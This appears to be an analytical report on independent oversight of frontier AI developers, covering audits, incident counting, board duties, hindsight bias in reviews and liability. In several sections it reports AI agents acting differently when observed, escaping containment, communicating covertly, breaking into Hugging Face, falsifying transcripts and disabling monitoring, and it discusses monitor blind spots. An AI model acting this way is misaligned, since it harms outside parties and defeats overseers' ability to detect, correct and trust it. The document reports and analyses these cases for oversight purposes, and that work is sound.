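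Some evidence suggests that models adjust to their audience. Krywko's *Can independent AI auditors keep up with frontier AI development?* describes an experiment in which Transluce gave models the same tasks while varying who appeared to be asking. The effects were small on average, but models tended to answer more cautiously when they seemed to be talking to an AI company's employees. Older models sometimes revealed in their written reasoning that they had recognised the person, but newer ones no longer do, which makes the behaviour harder to spot.

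Maurice Chiodo, a Cambridge mathematician who says he has audited around 30 AI companies, told Krywko that auditors must sample what a model does when it doesn't detect that it is being watched. Jacob Steinhardt, who leads Transluce, objected that random samples don't let anyone anticipate new problems. An overseer can use samples of real use to check whether test results hold in practice, but still needs tests for situations that haven't arisen yet.

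A model that believes it is being tested may also behave worse. Anthropic reconstructed part of an incident in which its Claude Mythos 5 model had attacked real systems while repeatedly stating that they were simulated. Two newer models took harmful actions less often than Mythos 5 in the reconstruction, and whenever they did, they had first stated that their surroundings were simulated. Because the surroundings were in fact simulated, Anthropic is cautious about applying the result to real use.

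The tests may be faulty. Caban (2026) argues in *Measurement Without Validity* that errors compound across the stages of a test. If flawed tasks lose 30% of the useful signal, an unrealistic setting loses 20% of what remains and poor grading loses 25% of the rest, only 42% is left. Caban presents this as a rough guide and not a proven law. He also cites a study that found flawed tasks in seven of ten popular benchmarks for AI agents. In one set of airline booking tasks, an agent could pass 38% by doing nothing. Using several graders wouldn't fix flawed tasks, since the graders could all agree about a task that measures the wrong thing.

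### Estimating the problems nobody has found

An overseer can estimate how many problems remain hidden by having two teams search separately. Suppose the first team finds 30 problems and the second finds 20, of which 12 also appear on the first team's list. The second team found 12 of the first team's 30, or 40%. If it found 40% of all problems, and that came to 20, there must be about 50 in total:

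30 × 20 / 12 = 50

The teams know of 38 different problems (30 + 20 − 12), so about 12 remain to be found. Ecologists use the same method to estimate animal populations, by marking the animals they catch and counting how many of those turn up in a second catch.

Chance alone could easily move the estimate by 10 in either direction. The estimate also depends on when two findings count as the same problem. With 10 matches instead of 12, it would rise to 60.

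The bigger danger is that both teams find the easy problems and miss the same hard ones, which is likely if they use the same AI model to search. If there were another 50 problems that neither team's methods could detect, the formula would still give 50 instead of the true total of 100. The estimate can also be too high. If one team concentrates on network security and the other on how models behave, they might share only three findings, and the formula would give 200. Both teams should therefore search the whole system, with different methods, before the developer fixes anything.

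### Two completed assessments

In March 2026, METR carried out the first embedded assessment of a frontier developer's internal systems, at Anthropic. That summer, it conducted an investigation at OpenAI with Redwood Research.

| | Anthropic, March 2026 | OpenAI, July–August 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Staff | One person from METR | Two people from METR and one from Redwood |
| Time | Three weeks | Six days over three visits |
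| Purpose | To find weaknesses in the monitoring of internal AI agents | To find out what the agents behind the Hugging Face break-in did and why |
| Access | Part of the monitoring system | About 1,300 transcripts, the agents' messages and conversations with nine researchers |
| General findings | Several weaknesses that Anthropic hadn't known about | About 1,200 agents that should have been isolated were communicating, and some 700 joined the attack |
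| Main limits | One assessor and a narrow scope | No access to the main model; safeguards and OpenAI's response were out of scope |

METR did red-teaming at Anthropic, which means it attacked a system to find weaknesses. According to Charnock and colleagues, METR thought one of the flaws would have been very hard to notice without specific knowledge of Anthropic's infrastructure. This is good evidence that inside access helps. But nobody knew how many weaknesses existed, so the exercise couldn't show what share METR had found. A second team working separately would have allowed a rough estimate of that share.

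The investigation at OpenAI concerned an incident, and its results are more useful for understanding the agents than for judging the company's oversight. Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt (2026), in *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration*, answered seven agreed questions, none of which covered how well OpenAI's safeguards had worked, whether its planned repairs would help or how the behaviour had arisen in training. The agreed period began on 26 June, but nearly all the transcripts dated from 7 July or later. According to The Decoder's *After Hugging Face incident, METR urges independent root cause investigations*, METR thinks a full investigation could take weeks or months.

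The investigators checked how complete their evidence was. OpenAI first gave them about 285 transcripts, chosen by searching for signs of the intrusion. When they pointed out the gaps, OpenAI supplied a much broader set. The investigators then picked 100 of the agents' messages at random and tried to trace each one to a transcript. They concluded that the agents in their data had written well over 95% of the relevant messages. Most transcripts still had small gaps, and agents had falsified small parts of at least 7% of them.

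METR took no payment, though it accepted free use of OpenAI's models for the analysis. Wijk and colleagues also admit that they knew their report might discourage developers from inviting investigators in future, and that this affected some of their decisions about wording and redactions. They stand by their conclusions, and their candour is reassuring, but any assessor that depends on invitations will face the same pressure.

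### The Hugging Face incident as a test of oversight

The break-in at Hugging Face tested OpenAI's oversight more severely than any exercise had. The dates below come from OpenAI's *Hugging Face Incident Technical Report* (2026).

| Date in 2026 | What happened | How OpenAI responded |
|---|---|---|
| Around 26 May | Agents reached the internet without permission, and an internal team noticed such activity | Nobody recognised its wider significance |
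| 27 June | A security tool flagged suspicious activity | On-call staff traced it to a hacking evaluation and advised that the run need not stop |
| 5 July | After an outage, staff found that agents had taken control of an internal software service | Staff took the service offline and tightened controls; hacking evaluations resumed on 7 July |
| 11–13 July | Agents broke into Hugging Face | OpenAI didn't notice |
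| 16 July | Hugging Face disclosed a break-in | OpenAI asked the next day, as a customer, whether its own data was affected |
| 19–20 July | Another alert led staff to connect their agents with the break-in | OpenAI told Hugging Face and began containing the agents |
| 21 July | | OpenAI disclosed the incident publicly |
| 25 July | | OpenAI stopped all training and use of the main model involved |

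The delay in detection depends on when the count starts. OpenAI made the connection 55 days after the signs in May, 23 days after the June alert, 15 days after discovering the compromised service and nine days after the attack on Hugging Face began. An overseer should publish all these intervals, because a developer that could choose the starting point might count from the alert on 19 July and report a delay of one day.

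The signs in May and June were visible, so the main failure came after detection. Different teams saw parts of the problem, and the leaders responsible for incidents didn't know in early July how significant the agents' communication was. The response on 5 July was quick, but it dealt only with the compromised service and didn't explain the agents' behaviour. Within two days after the evaluations resumed, agents had found another way to communicate.

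When staff made the June decision, they were looking at a test of hacking ability, in which suspicious activity is normal. To judge them fairly now, an assessor would need to know how many similar alerts had turned out to be harmless. OpenAI says only that, with hindsight, some early signals could have triggered an earlier response.

OpenAI's overseers also didn't end the attack. Activity on the agents' message board fell sharply by the end of 13 July, after many of the agents' runs had ended and while Hugging Face was responding separately. The alert that led OpenAI to learn what had happened came six days later. After a near miss, a developer has some reason to trust a safeguard if it prevented greater harm, but not if the runs simply ended.

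Once OpenAI understood what had happened, it acted much faster. It informed Hugging Face the same day and the public a day later. Containment took longer, and staff found one more version of the model still running on 29 July.

OpenAI's later target of raising alerts within 30 minutes wouldn't by itself have prevented the June mistake, because staff had the alert and misjudged it. Its new rule that staff must pause activity if they can't show that a severe alert is false might have helped, depending on whether they would have classed the alert as severe and whether they would have thought that tracing it to a known evaluation showed it was false. OpenAI also believes that its current monitoring would have called in the security team more than a day before the break-in. This is plausible, but an incident is easier to catch once you know what it looked like.

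People can also disagree about what almost happened in a near miss. One of the investigators, writing in a personal capacity on Planned Obsolescence, called the incident a major warning shot that might be the last one we get. OpenAI describes it as an outlier caused by a rare combination of impossible tasks, very persistent models and messages between agents, and adds that the safeguards on its products were absent. If OpenAI is right, the incident is weak evidence about its products, but it is still strong evidence about the oversight of its research, where its most capable models run first.

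### Anthropic searches its own records

After OpenAI's disclosure, Anthropic checked its own hacking evaluations for similar incidents. It reported in *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations*, published on 30 July 2026, that Claude models had gained unauthorised access to the systems of three organisations. According to Lowenstein Sandler's *What Anthropic's July 30 Evaluation Review Adds for Organizations Deploying AI Agents*, six of 141,006 runs were affected.

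That count was too low. The search had missed a set of transcripts from evaluations that also had internet access, which Anthropic found in August while gathering material for METR. They contained a fourth incident, from January. Preparing evidence for an outsider may therefore lead a developer to find incidents it had missed, before the outsider begins work.

Anthropic then widened the search to about 481 million transcripts. A first scan picked out 9.2 million with signs of internet access, and Claude reviewed those. The search found the four known incidents again and no others as serious.

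Checking whether a review finds the four known incidents again is like testing it with four planted faults. Finding all four is encouraging, but the 95% interval for the detection rate runs from about 40% to 100%. The rate for unknown incidents could also be lower, since the known ones were presumably among the easier ones to find. Using Claude to look for misconduct by Claude adds the risk that both share a blind spot. Anthropic found that one of its new types of monitor would have missed the Mythos 5 incident, though its live blocking monitors reliably caught such behaviour.

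Anthropic also changed its explanation of the incidents. In July it described them as closer to operational failures, because the models believed they were in a simulation. After a longer investigation, it concluded that the models had been reckless and had interpreted the evidence in a biased way. Its pre-release tests hadn't warned of misbehaviour this severe. An overseer that had acted on the July account might have fixed the network settings without changing the models.

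Anthropic has agreed to an independent investigation by METR, initially for eight weeks. METR may examine transcripts from outside the periods when the incidents occurred, and employees may share confidential information with it. This is broader than METR's access at OpenAI and should help show whether Anthropic's own searches missed anything.

### What a rising incident count means

Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026) notes that Anthropic and Meta both disclosed that their models had hacked real systems in the weeks after OpenAI's announcement. Part of this surge in announcements in the summer of 2026 came from better detection and fuller reporting. Anthropic's fourth incident had happened in January, and the company looked for incidents only because of what OpenAI had disclosed. Lowenstein Sandler cautions that two disclosures in nine days don't establish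 a pattern across the industry.

The published count is the number of incidents multiplied by the share that staff detect and the share of those that the developer reports. In this invented example, the count doubles from five to ten for three different reasons:

| | Incidents | Detected | Reported | Published count |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| First year | 20 | 50% | 50% | 5 |
| Second year, worse safety | 40 | 50% | 50% | 10 |
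| Second year, better detection | 20 | 100% | 50% | 10 |
| Second year, fuller reporting | 20 | 50% | 100% | 10 |

An overseer needs other data to tell whether a rise in reported incidents comes from better detection, fuller reporting or more incidents. If detection has improved, staff should also be finding more planted faults than they did a year earlier. If reporting has become fuller, an auditor who compares the developer's internal log with its published reports should see the gap shrinking. If neither has changed, more incidents are probably happening.

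A rise in incidents could still be due to growth in the number of agent runs. If incidents double from five to ten while runs grow from one million to four million, the public faces more incidents even though the rate per run has halved. Overseers should therefore publish both the count and the rate, and sort incidents by severity and by the date they happened. They could also run today's search methods on last year's transcripts, so that both years get an equally thorough search.

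Incident counts also depend on how an incident is defined. OECD's *OpenAI Investigates AI Agents Escaping Containment and Causing Security Breaches* (2026) classes the escapes at OpenAI as a hazard, not an incident, because no direct harm had yet occurred. A count using that definition would leave out one of the year's most important cases. The 80 incidents in California's lawsuit against OpenAI can't be compared with another company's total unless both counts use the same definition.

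### Decisions that changed after a challenge

Planted faults and incident counts show whether people notice problems, but an overseer also needs to know whether managers listen to them. Rosenbacke and colleagues propose a record for each important decision that lists who supplied the evidence, who objected and what they said, who decided, whether anyone could still reverse it, and what happened afterwards. They want it to cover choices made well before a release, such as which incidents to class as minor. Such a record of the June alert could have shown whether anyone at OpenAI objected to letting the run continue.

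A developer might make 200 such decisions in a year, face challenges to 40 of them and change ten. The next year it again faces 40 challenges but changes only two decisions. Its managers may have stopped listening, or they may have begun to fix problems before anyone objects. An assessor could find out by reading a sample of the 38 rejected challenges and checking whether the written replies answer them.

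Managers could inflate the number of changes by proposing an unreasonably risky plan and then settling for the version they wanted all along. They could also count trivial edits, or write down an objection only after agreeing to it. The record is much better evidence if the objector files the objection independently before the decision, and if an assessor separates changes that reduced a serious risk from the rest.

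METR and Redwood's objection to their first set of transcripts is a small real example. The broader set that followed let them expand and revise their report substantially. The objection clearly changed the investigation, but it didn't change a decision about training or releasing a model.

### Publishing build times, check times and the backlog

Rosenbacke and colleagues want developers to publish build and check times, which could give outsiders an early warning that assessors may not keep up. If the time to build a new model falls from 200 days to 50 while checking still takes 60, assessors will fall behind unless they can check several models at once. Publishing the two figures would reveal very little about how a model works.

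Neither figure measures quality. Checking time might fall from 60 days to 20 because assessors have better tools or because they skipped half the tests. The figures should come with a list of the planned checks and the number completed. Build times are also a poor guide to how quickly harm can develop. In July, agents broke into Hugging Face only three days after they began communicating in a new way, so a thorough check that ended two months later would have been too late to stop them.

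A developer could make its building time look longer by counting from the first research on the model instead of the start of training. It could make the checking time look longer by including the weeks that assessors spent waiting for access. It could also call a new model an update so that neither period is counted. To prevent this, a regulator could define when each period starts and ends and have the assessors confirm the dates. It could also require reports of both the number of days and the number of hours that assessors actually worked.

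The backlog of unresolved findings shows whether developers fix the problems that assessors find. Charnock and colleagues say that assessors' public reports should list the recommendations a developer hasn't yet addressed, and that the developer should publish its plans and progress. Suppose a developer begins a quarter with 40 serious findings open, receives 30 more and fixes 20. It ends the quarter with 50 open, and at that pace it would need two and a half more quarters to clear them even if no new ones arrived.

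The backlog of open findings may grow because assessors have become better at finding problems, or shrink because they have stopped looking. The overseer should therefore publish the number of new findings and repairs alongside the size of the backlog. It should also publish how long the oldest serious finding has been open, since a developer could fix dozens of easy problems while leaving the worst one untouched for a year.

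Developers can shrink a backlog of findings without fixing anything, by merging several findings into one, calling a serious problem minor, or closing a finding with a note that management accepts the risk. Assessors should therefore decide how serious each finding is and when to close it, and list accepted risks separately. They can also retest a random sample of the repairs. If three out of 20 supposedly fixed problems still exist, the failure rate in the sample is 15%, with a 95% confidence interval of roughly 3% to 38%. This calculation is similar to the one for planted faults and has the same weakness, because a developer that knows which repairs the assessors will retest can concentrate on those.

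## Judging boards and regulators without hindsight

When OpenAI's on-call staff let a run continue after the security alert of June 2026, they didn't know that the company's agents would break into Hugging Face two weeks later. People who do know tend to conclude that the staff made an obvious mistake. Perhaps they did, but mistakes are much easier to see once you know what followed. Hindsight causes the same difficulty for anyone who reviews the decisions of a board or a regulator.

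### How much the outcome changes the verdict

The best-known experiments on hindsight date from 1975, and a medical journal later reprinted them as *Hindsight ≠ foresight* (Fischhoff, 2003). People read about a war in 1814 between the British and the Gurkhas of Nepal, then estimated how likely each of four outcomes had been. One group did not know how the war ended, and each of the other four heard a different outcome. On average, the uninformed group gave a British victory a 34% chance, while the group that heard the British had won gave it 57%.

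In two further experiments, Fischhoff asked people to ignore the outcome and estimate what they would have thought if they hadn't known it, or what people who didn't know it had thought. They still overestimated how much anyone could have known. Someone reviewing a board's decision has to make the same kind of estimate about the board's members.

Attempts to repeat these results have had mixed success. Chen and colleagues (2021), in *Retrospective and prospective hindsight bias*, confirmed the second experiment's result with 890 people. But FORRT's *Hindsight is not equal to foresight*, an entry in a catalogue of replications, lists that success and two failures. In one failure, Seda and colleagues found no hindsight bias among 431 Brazilians. Blank and colleagues (2026), quoted by the psychologist Rubin, think researchers have overestimated how general the bias is. Hindsight bias is probably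 real, since many other experiments have found it, but its size varies too much for a reviewer to correct for it by subtracting a fixed amount.

In *Ex Post ≠ Ex Ante* (1995), Sam Kamin and Jeffrey Rachlinski tested how hindsight affects legal judgments. Participants considered a flood precaution that a city should pay for if the chance of a flood exceeded 10%. Of those who decided beforehand, 24% wanted the precaution. Of those who decided after a flood, 57% found the city negligent for not taking it. Kamin and Rachlinski warned another group about hindsight, but 56% of them still found the city negligent.

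The comparison isn't perfect, because the people judging beforehand imagined an administrative hearing and those judging afterwards imagined a trial. But people who knew about the flood also thought it had been more likely, so hindsight probably explains at least part of the gap. A city could have followed the advice of three-quarters of the people asked beforehand and still lost its case if most of those asked afterwards had judged it.

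Outcome bias can distort a verdict even when reviewers know the odds. In *Outcome Bias in Decision Evaluation* (1988), Jonathan Baron and John Hershey asked 20 students to rate medical decisions, such as a doctor's choice to perform a heart operation that kills 8% of patients. The students rated the same choice lower if the patient died. Aiyer, Kam and colleagues found the same bias among 692 people in *Outcomes Affect Evaluations of Decision Quality* (2023). Each of their participants saw only good or only bad outcomes, which is closer to a real review than the 1988 study, where each student saw both.

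Knowing the outcome biases experts' judgments too. Caplan, Posner and Cheney (1991) gave 112 anaesthetists descriptions of cases in which a patient had been injured, and varied only whether the injury was temporary or permanent. Changing the injury from temporary to permanent reduced the share of "appropriate" ratings for the care by 31 percentage points.

### What Delaware law asks of directors

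Courts have long dealt with this problem. Delaware law is the most relevant to AI, because OpenAI's main company and Anthropic are both Delaware corporations.

Under the business judgment rule, judges presume that directors made a decision on an informed basis, in good faith and in the honest belief that it served the company. Unless a shareholder rebuts this presumption, for example by showing that directors stood to gain personally, the court will not ask whether the decision was wise. The rule protects directors from being judged in hindsight, but it also protects mediocre decisions. One reason to accept this is that shareholders can spread their money across many companies, so they usually want directors to take some risks. That reason is weaker for frontier AI, because the public can't diversify away a catastrophe.

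Directors also have a duty to watch over the company between decisions. In the *Caremark* case of 1996, shareholders sued the directors of a health-care company after illegal payments to doctors had cost it about $250 million. Chancellor William Allen wrote that directors could be liable for an "utter failure" to try to set up a reporting system, though he thought such a claim might be the hardest in corporate law to win. Ten years later the Delaware Supreme Court adopted his standard and added that directors breach their duty if they have a reporting system but consciously fail to monitor it.

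Courts nearly always dismissed shareholders' cases of this kind at the first stage until *Marchand v. Barnhill* in 2019. Blue Bell, an ice-cream maker, had sold products contaminated with listeria, and three people died. According to the shareholder who sued, managers had received repeated warnings, but the board had no food safety committee, no regular discussion of the subject and no rule requiring managers to pass the warnings on. The Delaware Supreme Court let the case proceed because food safety was "mission critical" for a company that made only ice cream.

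Vice Chancellor Morgan Zurn applied the same reasoning to Boeing in 2021, allowing shareholders to sue its directors over the 737 MAX crashes. The shareholders had plausibly alleged that no board committee was responsible for aircraft safety, and that the directors had treated the first crash mainly as a public relations problem. Both cases settled before trial, so neither court decided whether the directors were liable. The Boeing settlement was $237.5 million, which the directors' insurers paid.

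Containing agents is arguably as central to a frontier developer as food safety is to an ice-cream maker. The developer's board should therefore have a committee that regularly discusses containment, a rule about which incidents managers must report, and minutes showing what the directors did about those incidents.

That standard is useful but easy to meet. Directors who tried in good faith but did the job badly would not be liable, so a board might pass with oversight that is only formal. The duty also mainly concerns illegal conduct. In 2009, the Court of Chancery dismissed most of a lawsuit against Citigroup's directors, including the claim that they had ignored warnings about the housing market. The court reasoned that misjudging a business risk is different from ignoring lawbreaking. A judge might treat a dangerous but lawful training run as a business risk. SB 53 narrows this gap, since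 a developer that breaks its own safety framework may now be breaking the law.

The lawsuits also compensate the company rather than the people its AI harms, because shareholders sue on the company's behalf. If an AI model did enormous damage to outsiders but cost its developer little, shareholders would have hardly anything to recover. Delaware's standards are a legal minimum, so meeting them is only weak evidence of good oversight by a board.

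### OpenAI's board in November 2023

OpenAI's board is a good test of these standards because most people judged it by what happened next. On 17 November 2023, four of its six directors removed the chief executive, Sam Altman, saying he had not been "consistently candid" with them. More than 700 of roughly 770 employees threatened to leave. Within five days, OpenAI had agreed to bring Altman back, and three of the four directors lost their seats.

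The directors had more information than they revealed. Ilya Sutskever, OpenAI's chief scientist and one of the four, testified in October 2025 in a lawsuit brought by Elon Musk that he had sent the independent directors a 52-page memo accusing Altman of a pattern of lying, and that much of the evidence came from Mira Murati, the chief technology officer. Helen Toner, another of the four, said in a 2024 interview that the board had learned about the launch of ChatGPT from Twitter and that Altman had repeatedly given it inaccurate information about the company's safety processes.

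But they had checked little of it. Sutskever testified that he hadn't verified some of the memo's claims with the people involved. The board did not raise its concerns with Altman before removing him, and it gave Microsoft, OpenAI's biggest investor, almost no notice. Toner said this was because Altman would have done everything he could to stop them if he had found out.

The new board hired the law firm WilmerHale to investigate. WilmerHale reviewed more than 30,000 documents and interviewed dozens of people. In March 2024, OpenAI published a summary of its conclusions:

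- The board had acted within its broad discretion, but Altman's conduct did not require his removal.
- The cause was a breakdown of trust, not concern about product safety, the pace of development or OpenAI's finances.
- The directors acted on a shortened timetable, without a full inquiry or a chance for Altman to respond.
- They did not expect their decision to destabilise the company.

OpenAI never published the full report, so outsiders can't check how WilmerHale weighed the evidence. The finding about product safety is also easy to misread, because directors can lose trust in a chief executive when they can't rely on what he tells them about safety, even if they don't think any current product is dangerous. OpenAI's chair, Bret Taylor, cited WilmerHale's conclusions when he responded to Toner's interview.

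A fair reviewer should separate the decision to remove Altman from the way the board carried it out. The removal was defensible if the directors reasonably believed that he was misleading them, because a board can't oversee a company if it can't trust its main source of information. Altman's return shows that employees and investors had the power to reverse the decision, not that it was wrong.

The execution was worse, and this criticism doesn't depend on hindsight. No deadline required the directors to act that Friday. They knew employees were about to sell shares at a valuation of roughly $86 billion, so they could have predicted that many would resist anything that threatened the sale. Secrecy was a plausible reason for not warning Altman, but not for failing to prepare an explanation for the staff. Sutskever himself testified that the process was rushed and the board was inexperienced.

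Delaware's business judgment rule would almost certainly have protected the directors anyway, since they appear to have acted in good faith and had some evidence. That protection doesn't mean their oversight was good.

### OpenAI's safety committee and Anthropic's trust

OpenAI's Safety and Security Committee has more explicit powers over safety than the company's board had in 2023. In October 2025, OpenAI reached agreements with the attorneys general of Delaware and California so that it could restructure. Under these agreements, the committee belongs to the non-profit OpenAI Foundation, and its chair, Zico Kolter, may observe the company's board but not sit on it. The committee can review how OpenAI develops and releases models, require extra safeguards, and halt a release even if OpenAI's own risk thresholds would allow it.

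The agreements are less explicit about training runs and internal tests. The committee may require safeguards there, but the strongest power the agreements describe is to halt a release, and OpenAI had not released the main model behind the Hugging Face break-in. A written power to halt internal use would remove any doubt that the committee can do so.

Kolter's testimony about the delays the committee requested is still the best evidence that the committee changes decisions. The committee could strengthen that evidence by publishing the missing dates and reasons.

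Anthropic's Long-Term Benefit Trust is further from individual decisions. Its trustees own no shares in Anthropic. They choose a majority of the directors and receive notice of certain major corporate actions, but they can't order anyone to halt a model. Once appointed, a director owes duties to the company and doesn't have to follow the trust's instructions.

The trust appointed Jay Kreps, a software executive, to the board in 2024 and Reed Hastings, a co-founder of Netflix, in 2025. These appointments show that the trust functions, but not that it has changed a decision about a model. Anthropic's chief executive announced the recent delay to pretraining, and it is unclear whether the trustees or their appointees had any part in it. The company could clear this up by disclosing how often the directors chosen by the trust have changed or blocked a safety proposal.

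### Was the Hugging Face break-in foreseeable?

California's attorney general, Rob Bonta, sued OpenAI on 16 November 2026. His *Complaint for Abatement, Injunction, Civil Penalties, and Other Equitable Relief* alleges that the break-in was "entirely foreseeable" because OpenAI knew the models were dangerous and tested them in a flawed environment without proper oversight. It also alleges that OpenAI broke its internal policies and misled the public about its safeguards.

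According to IBTimes UK's *California Sues OpenAI as 'Public Nuisance' Over Alleged Safety Failures*, California claims that OpenAI violated the Unfair Competition Law, which covers unlawful, unfair and fraudulent business practices. It also claims that OpenAI's testing was a public nuisance, meaning that it endangered a considerable number of people. No court has ruled on either claim.

OpenAI spokesman Drew Pusateri replied that the lawsuit appears to single out the company over a challenge that every major AI lab has identified. He added, according to the Associated Press' *California Sues OpenAI, Seeking Court-Ordered Changes After the Hugging Face Hack* (2026), that OpenAI had since published technical and independent reports, strengthened its safeguards and worked constructively with Bonta's office. Bonta disputes the last claim, alleging that OpenAI answered his subpoenas mostly with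 public information and redacted messages.

A reviewer testing Bonta's claim without hindsight would first separate what OpenAI could have known by 11 July, when the attack began, from what came out later.

| Alleged or reported fact | Known before the attack? | Bearing on foreseeability |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAI had warned about AI-powered cyberattacks for nearly a decade | Yes | Weak: it knew of the general danger, not of a particular fault |
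| OpenAI deliberately left safeguards off experimental models | Yes | Strong: it knew that a layer of protection was missing |
| Agents had reached the internet in May and triggered an alert in June | Yes, but staff misjudged the signs | Strong, unless most such signs turn out to be harmless |
| Agents had taken over an internal software service by 5 July | Yes | Very strong: agents had already broken through one barrier |
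| OpenAI lost control of agents more than 80 times during testing | Unclear for most cases | Depends on how many it knew about by July |
| Agents could suppress alerts and disable monitoring, as OpenAI reported in October | Apparently not | None for July, but relevant to later decisions |

The figure of 80, which gets the most press attention, is among the less useful facts for this question. It comes from OpenAI's own disclosures to the state, and IBTimes UK notes that it doesn't represent 80 separately confirmed cyberattacks. The takeover of the software service is much better evidence, because staff discovered it six days before the attack and resumed the evaluations two days later.

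People can also mean different things by "foreseeable". Nobody could have predicted that agents would attack Hugging Face on 11 July, but OpenAI could have predicted that agents might escape and attack someone. How likely a harm must be to justify a precaution depends partly on what the precaution costs. Suppose, with invented numbers, that keeping the evaluations off for another week would have cost $200,000 and halved the risk of a $20 million harm. Under the threshold rule, the delay was worthwhile if the chance of that harm exceeded 2%. OpenAI could therefore have been wrong to resume so soon, even if it is right that the incident was an outlier.

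OpenAI's reply that every major lab has the same problem is also a weaker defense than it sounds. Anthropic and Meta found or disclosed their own incidents after OpenAI's announcement, so those incidents are poor evidence of what the industry knew in June. Even if every developer took the same risks, that might not excuse them. In the 1932 case *The T.J. Hooper*, tugboats without working radios missed a storm warning and lost their barges. Few tugs carried reliable radios then, but Judge Learned Hand held the owners responsible, reasoning that an entire industry can be too slow to adopt a sensible precaution.

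The objection to being singled out is fairer when applied to enforcement. Bonta said in September that his office was also examining Anthropic, according to TheWrap, but so far he has sued only OpenAI over these incidents. A private suit, Irreplaceable Education Fund's *Complaint for Injunctive Relief for Violations of the Unfair Competition Law* (2026), which three other organisations joined, names Anthropic, Google, Meta and SpaceX companies as well as OpenAI.

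The review should cover Bonta's own record. Shopifreaks' *California attorney general Rob Bonta investigates OpenAI over the Hugging Face hack* (2026), citing POLITICO, reports that he cleared OpenAI's restructuring in 2025 after obtaining security commitments from the company. A reviewer should ask whether his office had reason at the time to demand stronger controls on internal testing.

Economic Security Project's *EyesOnOpenAI Coalition* (2026), a press release from May, urged Bonta to revisit the deal. The coalition was mainly worried that OpenAI was abandoning its charitable mission for profit. Counting this as a warning about agents escaping would be hindsight, because critics of a large company have usually given some warning, whatever goes wrong later.

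### How to run a fair review

A fair review asks whether a decision was reasonable given what the decision-makers knew or could have found out at reasonable cost. An independent body could run one in five steps:

1. Assemble the record as it stood on the date of the decision.
2. Mix the case with similar ones that ended well, including decisions not to act.
3. Give the cases to reviewers who don't know the outcomes, and have them write down their verdicts.
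4. Show the same cases to other reviewers who do know the outcomes, and compare the verdicts.
5. Use the outcome separately to decide what needs repair now.

The record should contain the original versions of the documents, alerts and objections that existed when the decision was made, along with how long people had to decide. For the June alert, it should also include a sample of similar alerts. If decision-makers had already written down what they expected, reviewers can check the decision against that. Blank and colleagues found no sign that registering predictions in advance protected researchers from hindsight bias, so writing down expectations may not change how people remember them, but it still lets someone else check them.

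Rosenbacke and colleagues suggest checking whether the decision-makers disclosed the evidence, stated the uncertainty, answered warnings in writing and did not retaliate against critics. They would defend a reasonable decision that turned out badly, but not one that ignored a warning without a written reason. If reviewers punish bad outcomes instead, people will avoid hard cases, like a surgeon who keeps his death rate low by refusing the sickest patients.

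Withholding the outcome is harder. Everyone in AI has heard of the Hugging Face break-in, so they would recognise the case even with the company's name removed. Reviewers from aviation or medicine might not recognise it if someone rewrote the technical details, though they would need help to understand it. This is less of a problem for most decisions, because few become famous.

Suppose three of ten reviewers who don't know the outcome call a decision unreasonable, and seven of ten who do know it say the same. With groups this small, a gap at least this large would arise by chance about 18% of the time. The gap is still a good reason to rely on the reviewers who don't know the outcome and to ask the others which fact in the original record justified their harsher verdict.

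An outcome is some evidence of how carefully a decision was made. In an invented example, a developer makes 100 release decisions, half careful and half careless. Serious incidents follow 2% of the careful decisions and 10% of the careless ones.

| | Careful | Careless | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Followed by an incident | 1 | 5 | 6 |
| No incident | 49 | 45 | 94 |

Five of the six decisions followed by an incident were careless, so it makes sense to investigate incidents. The sixth was careful, but a reviewer can identify it only by reading the record. A review of incidents alone would also miss 45 of the 50 careless decisions. If the reviewers added 20 decisions picked at random from those that ended well, they could expect to find about ten careless ones.

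Including decisions that ended well is especially important for regulators, because a regulator that decides not to act often leaves no file. In a 2028 review of the European Commission's choice to begin enforcement with requests for information, a fair sample would include incident reports on which the Commission took no action and demands that turned out to be needless. Otherwise, reviewers would see only the Commission's most famous failures and the successes it chose to advertise.

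### Does judging the process reward paperwork?

Critics of this approach reasonably object that organisations will learn to produce good records instead of making good decisions. Delaware's courts may already encourage this. The judges in the Blue Bell and Boeing cases drew conclusions from what the minutes left out, so a cautious lawyer would advise boards to mention safety in the minutes of every meeting.

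Even accurate records can become outdated. In *Board Oversight of AI*, Erpenbach describes how a company may approve an AI tool to support decisions, only for employees to start accepting whatever it recommends. The approval on file then no longer matches how the tool is used. She calls a clean process "evidence of diligence, not a substitute for it", and wants boards to check periodically what each system is actually doing and who relies on it. A board should also reconsider its approval when the provider updates the tool or when the tool is connected to new software.

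Reviewers can make paperwork harder to fake by testing some of the claims in it. If the minutes record that directors were satisfied with the monitoring, a reviewer can ask what detection rate they had seen and whether anyone had planted faults to measure it. If managers answered a warning in writing, an outside engineer can judge whether the answer made technical sense. Automatic time stamps would show whether staff logged an objection only after the decision.

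A board could consider all the evidence, answer every critic and still take an absurd risk. Reviewers should therefore judge the decision itself, not only the process, by asking whether a competent person with the same information could have thought the benefits outweighed the danger. This test leaves room for disagreement, but it stops a board from defending a reckless decision merely by showing that it documented its deliberations thoroughly.

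### Making developers pay for outcomes

Courts could avoid much of this argument through strict liability, which makes developers pay for the harm they cause, however careful they were. In a negligence claim, the victim must show that the developer failed to take reasonable care. Florida's June lawsuit over ChatGPT includes both kinds of claim, according to PPC Land's *Florida sues OpenAI and Sam Altman over ChatGPT public safety risks* (2026).

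Strict liability has the advantage that a court doesn't have to reconstruct what a developer should have foreseen. The developer, which knows the most about its models, decides which precautions are worth taking. If jurors are as prone to hindsight bias as Kamin and Rachlinski's participants were, negligence might come close to strict liability anyway, but it would also unfairly label careful people careless.

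Liability works badly for the largest harms, since a company can't pay more than it has. Suppose a developer worth $50 billion has a 1% chance of causing $1 trillion in damage. The expected harm is $10 billion, but the developer's own expected loss is at most $0.5 billion. It would therefore refuse to spend $2 billion on removing the danger, although society would gain an expected $8 billion if it did.

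Gabriel Weil, a law professor, proposes a partial remedy in *Tort Law as a Tool for Mitigating Catastrophic Risk from Artificial Intelligence* (2024). Courts would add punitive damages when a developer's conduct caused a small harm but could have caused a disaster too large for the developer to pay for. The damages would reflect the larger danger, which would give developers a reason to fear near misses. But jurors who had just heard about the actual harm would have to estimate how likely the disaster had been, so hindsight would still bias their judgment.

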